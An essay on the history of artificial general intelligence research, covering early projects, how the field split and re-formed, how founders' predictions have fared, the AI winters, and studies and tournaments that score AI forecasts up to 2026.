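# Judging early artificial general intelligence projects by their progress: the dispute over premature optimism

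## What an early-stage AGI project is, and what it means to judge one by its progress

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine able to learn and do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can do. Narrow AI handles a single task or domain, such as chess or medical diagnosis. Researchers have tried to build general intelligence since the 1950s. Many predicted success far too early, and many of their projects produced much less than they had hoped. Skeptics take this record as a reason to doubt that the goal is near, or that anyone can reach it at all. Proponents think the record justifies much less doubt, and some add that nobody should expect a half-built general intelligence to do anything impressive.

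The dispute is mostly about early-stage AGI projects, which aim at general intelligence but have so far built only part of their design. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, part of an online introduction to the field, Pei Wang (2007), a computer scientist at Temple University, divides a typical AGI project into a theory of intelligence in ordinary language, a formal model of that theory, and a program that implements the model. So a project can be early because its program is half-finished or because it has no program yet. Both kinds were common twenty years ago. In *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the opening chapter of a 2006 collection, Pennachin and Goertzel wrote that most of the projects in the book were at an early stage of engineering and that some were still designs. They admitted that none had been "terribly successful yet" as AGI, though several had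 proved useful on specialized problems.

Novamente, the system that Cassio Pennachin and Ben Goertzel were building themselves, illustrates what "part of the design" can mean. In one experiment reported in *Advances in Artificial General Intelligence*, a collection of papers from a 2006 workshop, researchers taught Novamente to play fetch in a simulated 3D world by rewarding it for partial success. They used its probabilistic logic component and some simple pattern-finding, but left out the evolutionary learning and the attention system that the full design called for. Another paper in the volume described what Novamente should do once all its major processes existed. Playing fetch is a modest result for a would-be general intelligence, but it is also a weak test of the design because the experiment left out large parts of it.

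The form of a half-built system also depends on how its builders work. Wang describes some who develop separate functions and connect them later, some who design an architecture for the whole system and then fill in its modules, and some who start from one core technique and extend it. Halfway through, the first kind of project may have several working parts that aren't yet connected, the second has a plan with gaps in it, and the third has a complete system that can't do much. A test that suits one approach could easily be unfair to another.

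### How the original aim split in two

John McCarthy coined the term "artificial intelligence" in 1955. According to *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023), it originally referred to machines with general intelligence, able to think, learn and reason the way humans do. One ambitious early attempt was the General Problem Solver, a program by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. It split a goal into smaller and smaller subgoals until simple rules of thumb could solve each one. It solved puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi, but it did not learn, and Pennachin and Goertzel argue that its rigidity limited the kinds of problems it could handle. Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Systems project was another large attempt in the 1980s.

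These efforts missed their original goals. Wang and Goertzel concede, in the *Introduction* to a 2012 collection on the theory of AGI, that in the view of most AI researchers the efforts also failed to make dramatic progress toward those goals. Mainstream researchers grew wary of overly ambitious research and, over the 1970s and 1980s, turned to problems in particular domains and to individual cognitive functions, such as vision or planning.

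People still disagree about whether this was a good move. In their widely used textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig describe a field that had become more rigorous, with researchers building on existing theories and basing their claims on theorems or experiments instead of intuition. Writing in 2012, Wang and Goertzel accept that applied AI achieved a lot, but they argue that its narrow results had not led to clear progress toward general-purpose systems, and that the field had become too fragmented for anyone to combine those results easily. *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* argues instead that when a programmer works out how to solve a problem and writes the solution down, the intelligence involved is largely the programmer's. If that is right, a narrow program's success is weak evidence about how close machines are to having general intelligence of their own, however well the program does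 its job.

The complaints about the split come from people who wanted the field to return to its original aim, and they should be read with that in mind. But nobody seems to dispute that the field started with a big aim, had disappointing projects, and retreated to smaller problems.

### How a separate community formed

By the early 2000s, it had become awkward for an AI researcher to admit to working on general intelligence. Pennachin and Goertzel compared its reputation to that of perpetual motion machines. Goertzel had done his doctorate in mathematics partly because academic AI had so little to do with what he privately called "real AI". He began collecting chapters for a book by people who were still working on general intelligence.

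"Real AI" was also the book's working title. Goertzel knew it would annoy people, since narrow AI is real too, so he emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who had worked for him, proposed "artificial general intelligence". In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that he didn't love the phrase, and that he later learned the researcher Mark Gubrud had already used it in a 1997 article. The book, *Artificial General Intelligence*, appeared in 2006, although most of its contents dated from 2002 and 2003.

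In May 2006 Goertzel and Bruce Klein, a futurist mainly interested in life extension, ran a free workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, that drew about 40 researchers. The organizers described AI as "poised" to move from specialized problem solving to human-level and general intelligence, in a statement quoted in The Kurzweil Library's *PowerPoints for First Artificial General Intelligence workshop available*. Goertzel was struck by how many attendees had been keeping their AGI ambitions, and in some cases actual projects, quiet for fear of their reputations. The first full conference took place at the University of Memphis on March 1–3, 2008, and Wang, Goertzel and Franklin (2008) edited its proceedings, *Artificial General Intelligence 2008*. A journal started in 2009.

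Funding was a concern from the start. Goertzel told Luke Muehlhauser in an interview (*Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, 2013) that a main goal had been to make it easier to attract funds or volunteers for his own projects. Klein had first tried to raise money directly from investors, struggled, and decided that it would help to raise the profile of AGI in general. So some of the people who argue for patience with unfinished systems were building such systems themselves and needed funders willing to wait. This doesn't make their arguments wrong, but it is a reason to judge the arguments rather than the confidence behind them. Pennachin and Goertzel thought Novamente had an excellent chance of reaching AGI, but they gave a similar caution in the next sentence, calling researchers' intuitions about their own projects "highly chancy".

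### Progress toward what?

Judging a project's progress requires some idea of its goal, and AGI researchers have never agreed on one. Wang and Goertzel wrote in 2007 that an AGI needs only the potential to solve any problem in any domain "given proper experience", not the ability to solve every kind of problem. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as something that can match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for a system that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level.

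How close a program is to AGI depends on which of these definitions is used. A program that knows almost nothing but can slowly learn anything someone teaches it might be most of the way there on the 2007 definition. On the well-educated-adult definition, it would score badly until it had been educated, and no employer would want it before then.

Judgments of existing systems also depend on the definition of AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) uses evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test, against several families of definition, the claim that current generative AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under a definition based on task performance, but not under definitions based on human psychological tests or on how efficiently a system learns new skills. Under the economic definition,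 it could not be judged without evidence that machines were replacing labor. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, so the verdicts are open to argument, but it seems clear that more facts about the systems would not by themselves have produced agreement. Definitions don't explain all the disagreement about AGI, though. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, in the same organizations and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions about when it will arrive.

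### Three things to judge, and three questions to ask

Arguments about AGI's track record often shift between judging a single project, a line of research (such as neural networks or logic-based reasoning), and the whole field. Pennachin and Goertzel think this happened with the Fifth Generation project. In their view, it failed because it had no underlying theory of mind, but other researchers wrongly concluded from its failure that trying to build an integrated general intelligence was a bad idea in itself.

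The field is also very mixed, which makes it riskier to judge the whole field by one project. Wang's June 2007 talk outline, also titled *Artificial General Intelligence*, lists thirteen active projects. Among them are Cyc, a huge hand-written store of common-sense facts; Cog, a humanoid robot; and AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that no computer can run. Poor progress on Cog is not obviously evidence against AIXI, but a single project that reached AGI would show that the field's goal is achievable.

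Judging any of these involves at least three questions: whether it will ever succeed, whether it will succeed soon, and whether it deserves money now.

The answers can differ widely, as an invented example shows. A small team sets out to build a general learner from five components and promises to finish in five years. After three years, it has spent $3 million and completed two components. Its simulated robot can fetch a named object about half the time. In one summer, a student writes a special-purpose program that does the same task nine times out of ten.

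- **Will it ever succeed?** The result says little. Three components don't exist yet, and nobody has seen all five run together. Someone who gave the design a 5% chance at the outset might now say 4%.
- **Will it succeed soon?** Here the result is quite informative. At a year and a half per component, the team needs another four and a half years, not two, and that assumes the remaining components are no harder than the finished ones.
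- **Does it deserve money now?** It depends on who is paying. Finishing would cost another $4.5 million at the current rate. If success would be worth $1 billion, a 4% chance of it is worth $40 million, and a funder who can afford to lose the stake should probably carry on. A funder who wants objects fetched should hire the student. And a funder who is *certain* that the design will work eventually might still wait ten years for cheaper computers.

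For the team's line of research, the same result is one report from one small group, and it is almost no evidence about the field as a whole. Results from forty such teams over forty years would be stronger evidence, and probability theory can help estimate how much stronger.

### The objections to AGI research

Wang and Goertzel's introduction to the 2006 workshop volume, published in 2007, replied to eight common objections to AGI research. In the order that Wang gives them, they are:

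1. AGI is impossible.
2. There is no such thing as general intelligence.
3. General-purpose systems are worse than special-purpose ones.
4. Current AI already includes AGI.
5. It is too early to work on AGI.
6. AGI is nothing but hype.
7. AGI research is not fruitful.
8. AGI is dangerous.

People still make several of these objections. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human intelligence is not really general, and cites a theorem that no single learning algorithm works best on every problem. These are roughly objections 2 and 3. But most of the objections don't depend on any particular project's progress. If AGI is impossible in principle, a promising prototype doesn't make it possible, and if AGI is dangerous, good progress increases the danger.

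Three objections to AGI research matter when judging projects by their progress: that it is too early, that it is hype, and that it is not fruitful. Critics who say it is too early accept that AGI may be possible but deny that now is the time to pursue it directly. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) still argues this, on the grounds that the intermediate capabilities any AGI would depend on are not yet good enough. The charge of hype is about promises, and the obvious evidence for it is the long run of failed predictions. The charge that the research is not fruitful depends most directly on interim results, since critics ask what decades of work have produced. These objections are distinct, though easy to confuse. A project could be honest about its prospects and still be premature, or it could produce useful work while its founders make absurd promises. Wang and Goertzel's replies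 to the objections are part of the proponents' wider argument that past failure is weak evidence about eventual success.

Much of the later argument is about what could count as evidence. Skeptics hold that early success misleads, because a program that handles a simple version of a problem may not lead to one that handles the full version. Proponents hold that past failure proves little. Some of them, including Goertzel, also say that partial progress toward AGI can't be measured usefully, at least not by testing an unfinished system on one task after another. Anyone who says this should also be careful about citing their own good demonstrations. Other researchers think partial progress can be measured, usually by combining results on many different abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues combine theirs into a score from 0% to 100%. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), at Google DeepMind,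 say there is "no clear framework for measuring progress" toward AGI and propose one based on ten cognitive faculties. Their co-author Shane Legg gave Goertzel the name for his book.

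## What AI researchers predicted, and how the predictions have fared

The charge that AGI research is hype rests largely on a few predictions that eminent researchers made between 1957 and 1970. Later accounts do not always match what the researchers wrote. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, tracked down many of the original statements for the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder that wanted to know whether past hype was a reason to discount present forecasts. He concluded that the early optimism was real and peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that people often exaggerate it.

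| Who and when | Prediction | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | A computer will be world chess champion | 1967 | A computer beat the champion in 1997 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | 1967 | Missed |
| Simon, 1960 | Machines will be capable of "any work that a man can do" | 1980 | Missed, if taken literally |
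| Good, 1962 | A machine with the ability of a young Newton, then an explosion in science | 1978 | Missed |
| Minsky, 1967 | The problem of creating AI will be "substantially solved" | "Within a generation" | Missed |
| Good, 1970 | A machine far better than any person at all intellectual activities | 1984–2004 | Missed |

### The founders' forecasts

In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Claude Shannon and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM proposed a two-month, ten-person summer study at Dartmouth College. They hoped to find out how machines could use language, form concepts and improve themselves, and they expected "a significant advance" on at least one of these problems. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, think this forecast went badly wrong, although it looked like the most reliable one available at the time. The organizers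 had experience with real computers, broke their plan into parts, and understood that exhaustive search was inefficient. But they judged a task's difficulty by how hard humans find it, so they had no reason to suspect that English would be harder for a machine than complicated mathematics. The IBM 701, which Rochester had designed, had about nine kilobytes of memory, so anyone who expected intelligence from it was also assuming that most of the brain's processing is wasted.

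In *Heuristic Problem Solving*, Simon and Newell (1958) made four predictions for the next ten years, which Herbert Simon had delivered in a banquet speech in Pittsburgh on November 14, 1957. They predicted that a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, that a computer would write music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. Simon also said that machines would handle the full range of problems open to the human mind "in a visible future", but gave no date.

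Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think Learn and Create Arrived* (2020) includes extracts that describe the evidence Simon and Newell had. One program had learned to tell an O from an A. Another, by Newell, Simon and J. C. Shaw, found proofs of theorems. One computer designed small electric motors, and another played "a pretty fair game of checkers". Simon made the predictions even though he told the audience that successful examples were "still very few".

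The chess prediction is the easiest to check. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, on May 11, 1997 (Hoekenga, *Mind over Machine*), so the win took forty years instead of ten. In a recollection on the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* page, a man who read about the program behind the prediction at the time remembers laughing at it because he "knew too much about chess". The predictions about music and psychology are harder to score. The wording quoted by Gigerenzer and Goldstein allows theories in psychology to be programs *or* qualitative statements about them, which could cover a great deal.

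Simon never retracted his predictions. When a philosopher wrote to ask for the source of the one about chess (Rapaport and Simon, 1998, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*), Simon replied that the four predictions had been "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and that he would make them again for the same reasons. He had a point about the direction of events, but "within ten years" was part of the prediction, and probably the most important part for a funder.

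I. J. Good, a mathematician and cryptologist, kept revising his predicted dates. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, give or take a factor of one and a half, or about 13 to 30 years. In 1962 he named 1978, at a cost of between $50 million and $5 billion. He thought the main difficulty was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He reasoned that many times the money would then probably produce a machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby, and a little more would produce a baby Newton. People could educate the machine and ask it to design a better one. By 1970 his date had moved sixteen years later, to 1994, give or take ten years. Good deserves some credit for giving error bars, but even the latest dates they allowed have passed.

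Minsky was cautious at first. In 1961 he wrote that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within his generation's lifetime (he was 33, and died in 2016). Also in 1961, he told a panel that the IBM 704, a 1950s computer, might conceivably be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas if it had more memory, though he doubted it. Muehlhauser points out that a Samsung Galaxy S6 phone is 2.9 million times faster than the 704. By 1967 Minsky was "convinced" that few parts of the intellect would remain beyond machines within a generation, which means by 1997 if a generation is thirty years.

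### Two quotations that mislead

Simon's 1960 statement that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do" is one of the most quoted predictions in the history of AI. It comes from an essay on whether machines would manage corporations. In the next sentence, Simon wrote that he expected people to keep their greatest comparative advantage in handling rough and changeable surroundings, in some kinds of problem solving, and in services that need face-to-face contact. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was predicting anything like AGI.

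Even in context, Simon's claim about technology was very strong and, read literally, false in 1980. It was consistent with his economics because comparative advantage depends on who is *relatively* better at a job. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, gives the standard example of a person who is better than a colleague at both management and secretarial work, but who should still leave the secretarial work to the colleague if the gap in management is larger. In the same way, people would still have work even if machines were capable of every job. The context does change the picture of Simon as someone who expected machines to replace everybody, and Langlois finds that the essay's predictions about work "hold up remarkably well".

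A prediction attributed to Marvin Minsky in 1970 may not be his. That November, *Life* magazine ran an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a robot at Stanford. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being, and that it would reach genius level a few months later. Minsky denied having said this and wrote a long rebuttal. In an interview published in 1997, he called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that Darrach had described demonstrations that never took place. The article also misspelled the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and claimed that Shakey could explore the moon for months without guidance, though it could barely get down a straight corridor.

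This does not prove that Minsky was a pessimist in 1970. He later said he had shared McCarthy's view that success might take anywhere from four to four hundred years, but the earliest record Muehlhauser could find of him endorsing it dates from 1981. The safest course is to replace the *Life* quotation with the 1967 one, which Minsky published himself. The record of early predictions is still poor without the doubtful quotations, because the chess prediction, Good's dates and Minsky's "generation" are well documented.

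### The researchers who expected less

Most early AI papers contain no predictions about how fast the field would advance. Muehlhauser suggests that researchers who doubted that progress would be fast may have had less reason to write about it. If so, the published forecasts make researchers as a group look more optimistic than they were.

Some researchers expressed doubts. Shannon had signed the Dartmouth proposal, but by 1961 he thought that pattern recognition and translation might need a different kind of computer, in which no single component did an easily described job. In 1963 he compared AI research to drilling for oil, with "many dry holes, a few gushers". He thought that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist and computer scientist, proposed in 1960 that people and computers should work as partners in the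 meantime. He cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much military thinking on their own before 1980. He wrote that this would leave about fifteen years to use the partnership, but that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500".

The optimists also failed to persuade some of the people they argued with. At the 1961 panel, John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs who admitted he was no expert on computers, lectured on the limits of the programs of the time. McCarthy told him that his general picture was "almost completely false". Minsky then offered to bet that the IBM 704 could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. Pierce replied that these were "nice bets" but asked how long they would have to wait.

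McCarthy's views are hard to determine. In 1977 he said that AI needed conceptual breakthroughs, or "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", and would take "five to 500 years", a range he had already given in 1972. But the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that McCarthy had founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade, and in 2006 McCarthy said that AI was "harder than we thought". He may well have adopted the five-to-500-year range because of his experience in the 1960s, rather than believing it from the start.

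Muehlhauser asks whether he would have seen through the hype. He thinks he might not have if he had studied the question for fewer than fifteen hours, mostly by talking to people like Simon and Minsky. With more than forty hours, he thinks he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce, especially after 1965, when the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a detailed critique. He admits he can't know this, because he can't forget how the predictions turned out.

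Better evidence about ordinary researchers comes from a survey. In 1972, sixty-seven British and American computer scientists who worked in or near AI gave their views on when computers would have adult human-level intelligence. Of those who answered, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50 years. Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, published the results, but AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* gives few details of the method and leaves open whether Michie ran the poll himself. (AI Impacts is a research project on the future of AI.)

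The median answer in Michie's 1972 survey was that AGI was fifty years away, which pointed to 2022. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* compares this with ten surveys made since 2005 and finds only two with a more distant median. Michie's survey seems to have offered just five possible answers, with none between twenty and fifty years, so someone who expected AGI in 35 years had to round up or down. Still, it covers far more people than the famous quotations do. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* counts 63 respondents, compared with only eleven other known predictions from before 1980. The largest group of respondents said AGI would take more than fifty years, and they were right.

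The 1972 survey is good evidence that most of the field did not expect AGI soon at that time, but weak evidence about what researchers expected when Simon and Good made their boldest predictions. By 1972 researchers had lived through several disappointments, including a 1966 report that led the US government to cancel its funding for machine translation. The same people might have given much earlier dates in 1960.

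### What the 1980s boom was about

AI's history is often told as two cycles of hype and collapse, one ending in the 1970s and the other in the late 1980s. Muehlhauser thinks researchers were too optimistic about AGI in only one of them, while a skeptic who believes both were about AGI can say that researchers made the same mistake twice.

He finds that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The boom of the early 1980s was about expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from specialists in a narrow field. R1, a program that helped the Digital Equipment Corporation configure computer orders, was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. A 1982 article in *Fortune* opened with talk of "genuine intelligence" but was mostly about how difficult even simple,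 narrow programs were to build.

Muehlhauser also looked for forecasts from the period that gave a date for human-level AI. He found only three from individuals between 1971 and 1992 in a collection assembled by other researchers, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three were based on extrapolating computer power until it matched an estimate of the brain's, and had little to do with expert systems.

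This last argument is weaker than it looks, because Muehlhauser warns that the collection is probably biased and says he found several forecasts it had missed. Japan's Fifth Generation project also promised "intelligent computers", which is not obviously a narrow goal. He calls the evidence mixed and only leans toward his conclusion. But the conclusion seems right for most of the spending, since companies were buying programs to configure orders and diagnose faults. If so, the later collapse is mostly evidence about the market for expert systems, and skeptics who count it as a second failed attempt at AGI probably overstate what it shows.

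AI researchers were worried well before the collapse. In 1984, near the height of the boom, their professional association held a panel discussion, later published as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985). The moderator, Drew McDermott of Yale, described a worst case for the next five years in which autonomous vehicles and the Fifth Generation project would fail, every startup would close, and everybody would hurriedly rename their research to avoid the words "artificial intelligence". He said that some people called this the "AI Winter". Muehlhauser credits the panel with introducing the term, although McDermott's wording suggests that colleagues were already using it. McDermott did not think this worst case was likely, and wanted researchers to prevent it by disciplining themselves and educating the public.

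Another panelist, Roger Schank, also of Yale, recalled that a colleague had warned him ten years earlier that he was promising too much. Schank had answered that he could probably do it all in ten years. "It's been ten years," he told the audience. "I haven't done them." He now thought that fifty years might not be enough. But he did not want researchers to aim lower, and he was frightened that they were leaving the hard scientific problems to build products.

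Historians don't agree about the earlier winter either. Some date it from about 1973, when American military funding fell and the British government acted on James Lighthill's critical report. But Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher who wrote a history of the field, calls roughly 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes", because the promise of applications kept overall funding up. Funding for AI did not always rise and fall with belief in AGI.

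### Attempts to keep score

A few famous mistakes can't show whether AGI forecasts are bad in general, so Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, examined a much larger set. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with advanced AI, had collected 257 predictions about AI from literature published since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI.

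To compare the predictions, Stuart Armstrong turned each into a single year. He used the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, the year given a 50% chance if there was one, and the median for a group of experts. He didn't adjust the dates of people who had predicted only partial AI, or superintelligent AI. He had to interpret a few phrases, such as "during this century", which could mean a range or a deadline. He then marked each forecaster as an expert or a non-expert.

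Armstrong and Sotala found that experts often disagreed by fifty years or more. About a third of expert predictions (21 of 62) put AGI between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of 33 non-expert predictions. The fifteen predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern, so people seem to have been placing AGI about twenty years away for decades. The data did not support the popular theory that forecasters expect AGI just in time to save them from dying. Of the 55 predictions for which Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 fell within five years of the forecaster's likely death.

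Armstrong and Sotala had reasons to expect AI predictions to be poor. Research on expert judgment has found that specialists do well at repeated tasks with quick feedback and badly at unique tasks without feedback. Forecasting AGI is close to the worst case. They also distinguish "grind", progress that comes from steady work and money, from insight. People can forecast grind fairly well, but Armstrong and Sotala argued that nobody would know how to put a date on a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and that AGI might need several insights of that kind.

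The study found that experts and laypeople make similar predictions. It is often summarized as showing that experts are no better than laypeople, which slightly overstates the result. Most of the predicted dates were still in the future in 2012, so nobody could say who was more accurate, as the paper acknowledges. The comparison with failed predictions is also weak, because it rests on fifteen cases, and a prediction could only have failed by 2012 if it was old or gave a fairly short deadline. The disagreement among experts is stronger evidence that their predictions are unreliable, because if two forecasts are fifty years apart, at least one is wrong by 25 years or more.

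Armstrong's conversions do not seem to have mattered much. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* reinterprets the same collection by separating the date by which a forecaster thought AGI likely from the date until which they thought it unlikely. The medians were 2037 and 2033, respectively, compared with 2030 in the original.

Muehlhauser raises a more serious objection, which is about whose predictions these were. He looked at a later version of the collection, with 65 forecasts by individuals, and found that about 70% came from three groups:

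- Five were early forecasts by the first AI scientists.
- Eighteen came from a close-knit circle of futurists who had met on mailing lists in the 1990s.
- Twenty-three came from a single series of interviews that the blogger Alexander Kruel held in 2011 and 2012.

The collection's compilers had ties to the second group, and most of Kruel's interviews appeared on a website created by the Singularity Institute. Compilers with different contacts might have found different forecasts. The collection is therefore more like a record of a few conversations than a sample of expert opinion, and the cluster of forecasts at about twenty years could partly reflect what people in one circle told each other.

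There is some evidence that people who volunteer predictions, and people who choose to work on AGI, tend to expect it sooner than the rest of the field. AI Impacts (2015) found that surveys give dates about a decade later than voluntary public statements do. An analysis of the same collection (AI Impacts, 2015) also found that AGI researchers were much more optimistic than other AI researchers. The six earliest predictions all put AGI less than thirty years away, the collection's median, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time. Someone who reads only the statements of these two groups will therefore think the field expects AGI sooner than it does.

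The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil is a useful comparison because he made many predictions that could be checked. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he described the technology of 2009. Armstrong and colleagues split this description into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to judge them, counting anything that had come true by 2011. The volunteers rated 42% of them true or weakly true. That is quite good for specific claims made ten years ahead, and most of this success came from assuming that computers would keep improving at the same exponential rate. In his own reviews, Kurzweil gave himself 102 out of 108 on one count and 127 out of 147 on another. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that his model deserved more trust than his judgment.

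### Forecasts since 2020

The results of a large forecasting tournament show that it would have been a mistake to add a few decades to every forecast about AI. That correction was tempting because, until recently, almost all the known errors were predictions that AI would advance sooner than it did.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were either specialists in a relevant subject or "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events. By mid-2025 the Institute could score 38 of the questions. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament* describes the results of four that concerned AI. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, and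 QuALITY is a test of reading long texts. The percentages are the chances each group gave to the results that AI systems actually achieved.

| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
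| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Specialists and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters, who doubted rapid progress more, did worse. But both groups expected too much from green hydrogen and carbon-capture machines, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individually, neither specialists nor superforecasters beat the two simple rules of assuming that nothing will change or that the current trend will continue.

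These are results on narrow tests, and a high score in mathematics is not AGI. The same few years of progress in language models also produced all four surprises, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. Still, that surprise went in the opposite direction from those of the 1960s.

The Institute now runs a regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics that each carry a million-dollar prize. Across all the panel's questions, experts disagreed widely with one another and were quite unsure of their own answers.

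*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) describes a survey from April and May 2026 in which the median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. If AGI does arrive before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

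Given this condition, the experts' answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), and their even-odds date would be some years later. The definition is also demanding. A system that could do nearly everything a good lawyer, accountant and engineer does, but was weak in one other profession, would not meet it.

The way the panel asks its questions also causes problems. The survey asked when more than half of the panel would *agree* that AGI existed, rather than when it would exist. Forecasts about other people's opinions are easy to misread. According to a comment on Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the Institute had to revise an earlier report after critics pointed out an error of this kind. Another critic complained in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) that the panel's respondents had to choose among three scenarios for 2030,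 the slowest of which was already close to AGI. Anyone who expected less progress had no suitable answer.

The same survey asked experts to forecast results from METR, a group that tests AI systems. METR measures the length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete, based on how long the tasks take a human expert. When the survey opened on April 20, 2026, the best system could complete tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% success. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, so most of the expected increase had happened in under three weeks.

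Murphy and colleagues found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. In 2025 Anthropic said that it expected systems with the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners by late 2026 or early 2027. *2025 in AI predictions*, by jessicata, includes this forecast, and a reader there objected that it was more modest than it seemed. Anthropic had described tasks that would take a laureate hours, days or perhaps weeks, while a discovery worth a Nobel Prize takes years. As of December 2026 the deadline has not passed, and people will probably disagree about whether the forecast came true.

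Some of the leaders' shorter-term forecasts have already missed their deadlines. On March 10, 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of code in "three to six months". Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* counts this as a failure because the most generous public figures for large technology companies were 25% to 30%. It has less confidence in this verdict because Amodei did not specify whose code he meant. By late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories. Amodei's forecast was too early, but by far less than the chess prediction, which missed its deadline by thirty years.

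Independent forecasters have revised their dates for AGI quickly, and often in the same direction at the same time. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* (2026) tracks people who have published several dates. In 2023 and 2024 they tended to move their dates earlier. In 2025 almost all who revised moved them later, including three researchers at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid progress. Between January and April 2026 everyone who revised moved earlier again. The post's author remarks that ideal forecasters should not be able to predict the direction of their own next revision, because they would already have accounted for any expected change. Good moved his date back by two years for every year that passed, but the forecasters of 2026 have been wrong in both directions, which makes it much harder to know how to correct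 for their mistakes.

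## The skeptics' case: early success does not show that the goal is near

The people who made the failed predictions of the 1950s and 1960s had usually just seen a program do something new, and skeptics think they inferred too much from it. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Israeli philosopher and linguist who organized the first international conference on machine translation in 1952, called this mistake "the fallacy of the first step". When a computer does something badly that it recently could not do at all, people assume that with more development it will do it well. Bar-Hillel thought the step from doing it badly to doing it well was usually much longer than the first, as Forbes' *Lessons Learned From Computer Conversations And Taming AI 70 Years Ago* (2023) recounts.

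In the first year of research on machine translation, programmers solved so many problems that a working system seemed close. But these were the easy problems, and the few that remained were very hard. In *A Demonstration of the Non-Feasibility of Fully-Automatic High-Quality Machine Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1959) argued that machines working alone could not match good human translators. In his best-known example, a story about a boy looking for his toy box includes the sentence "The box was in the pen." A reader knows that this means a playpen, because a toy box would not fit inside a pen for writing. A machine could not work this out from grammar and a dictionary alone. It would have to know roughly how big things are, along with countless similar facts, and Bar-Hillel thought it was hopeless to try to supply them all.

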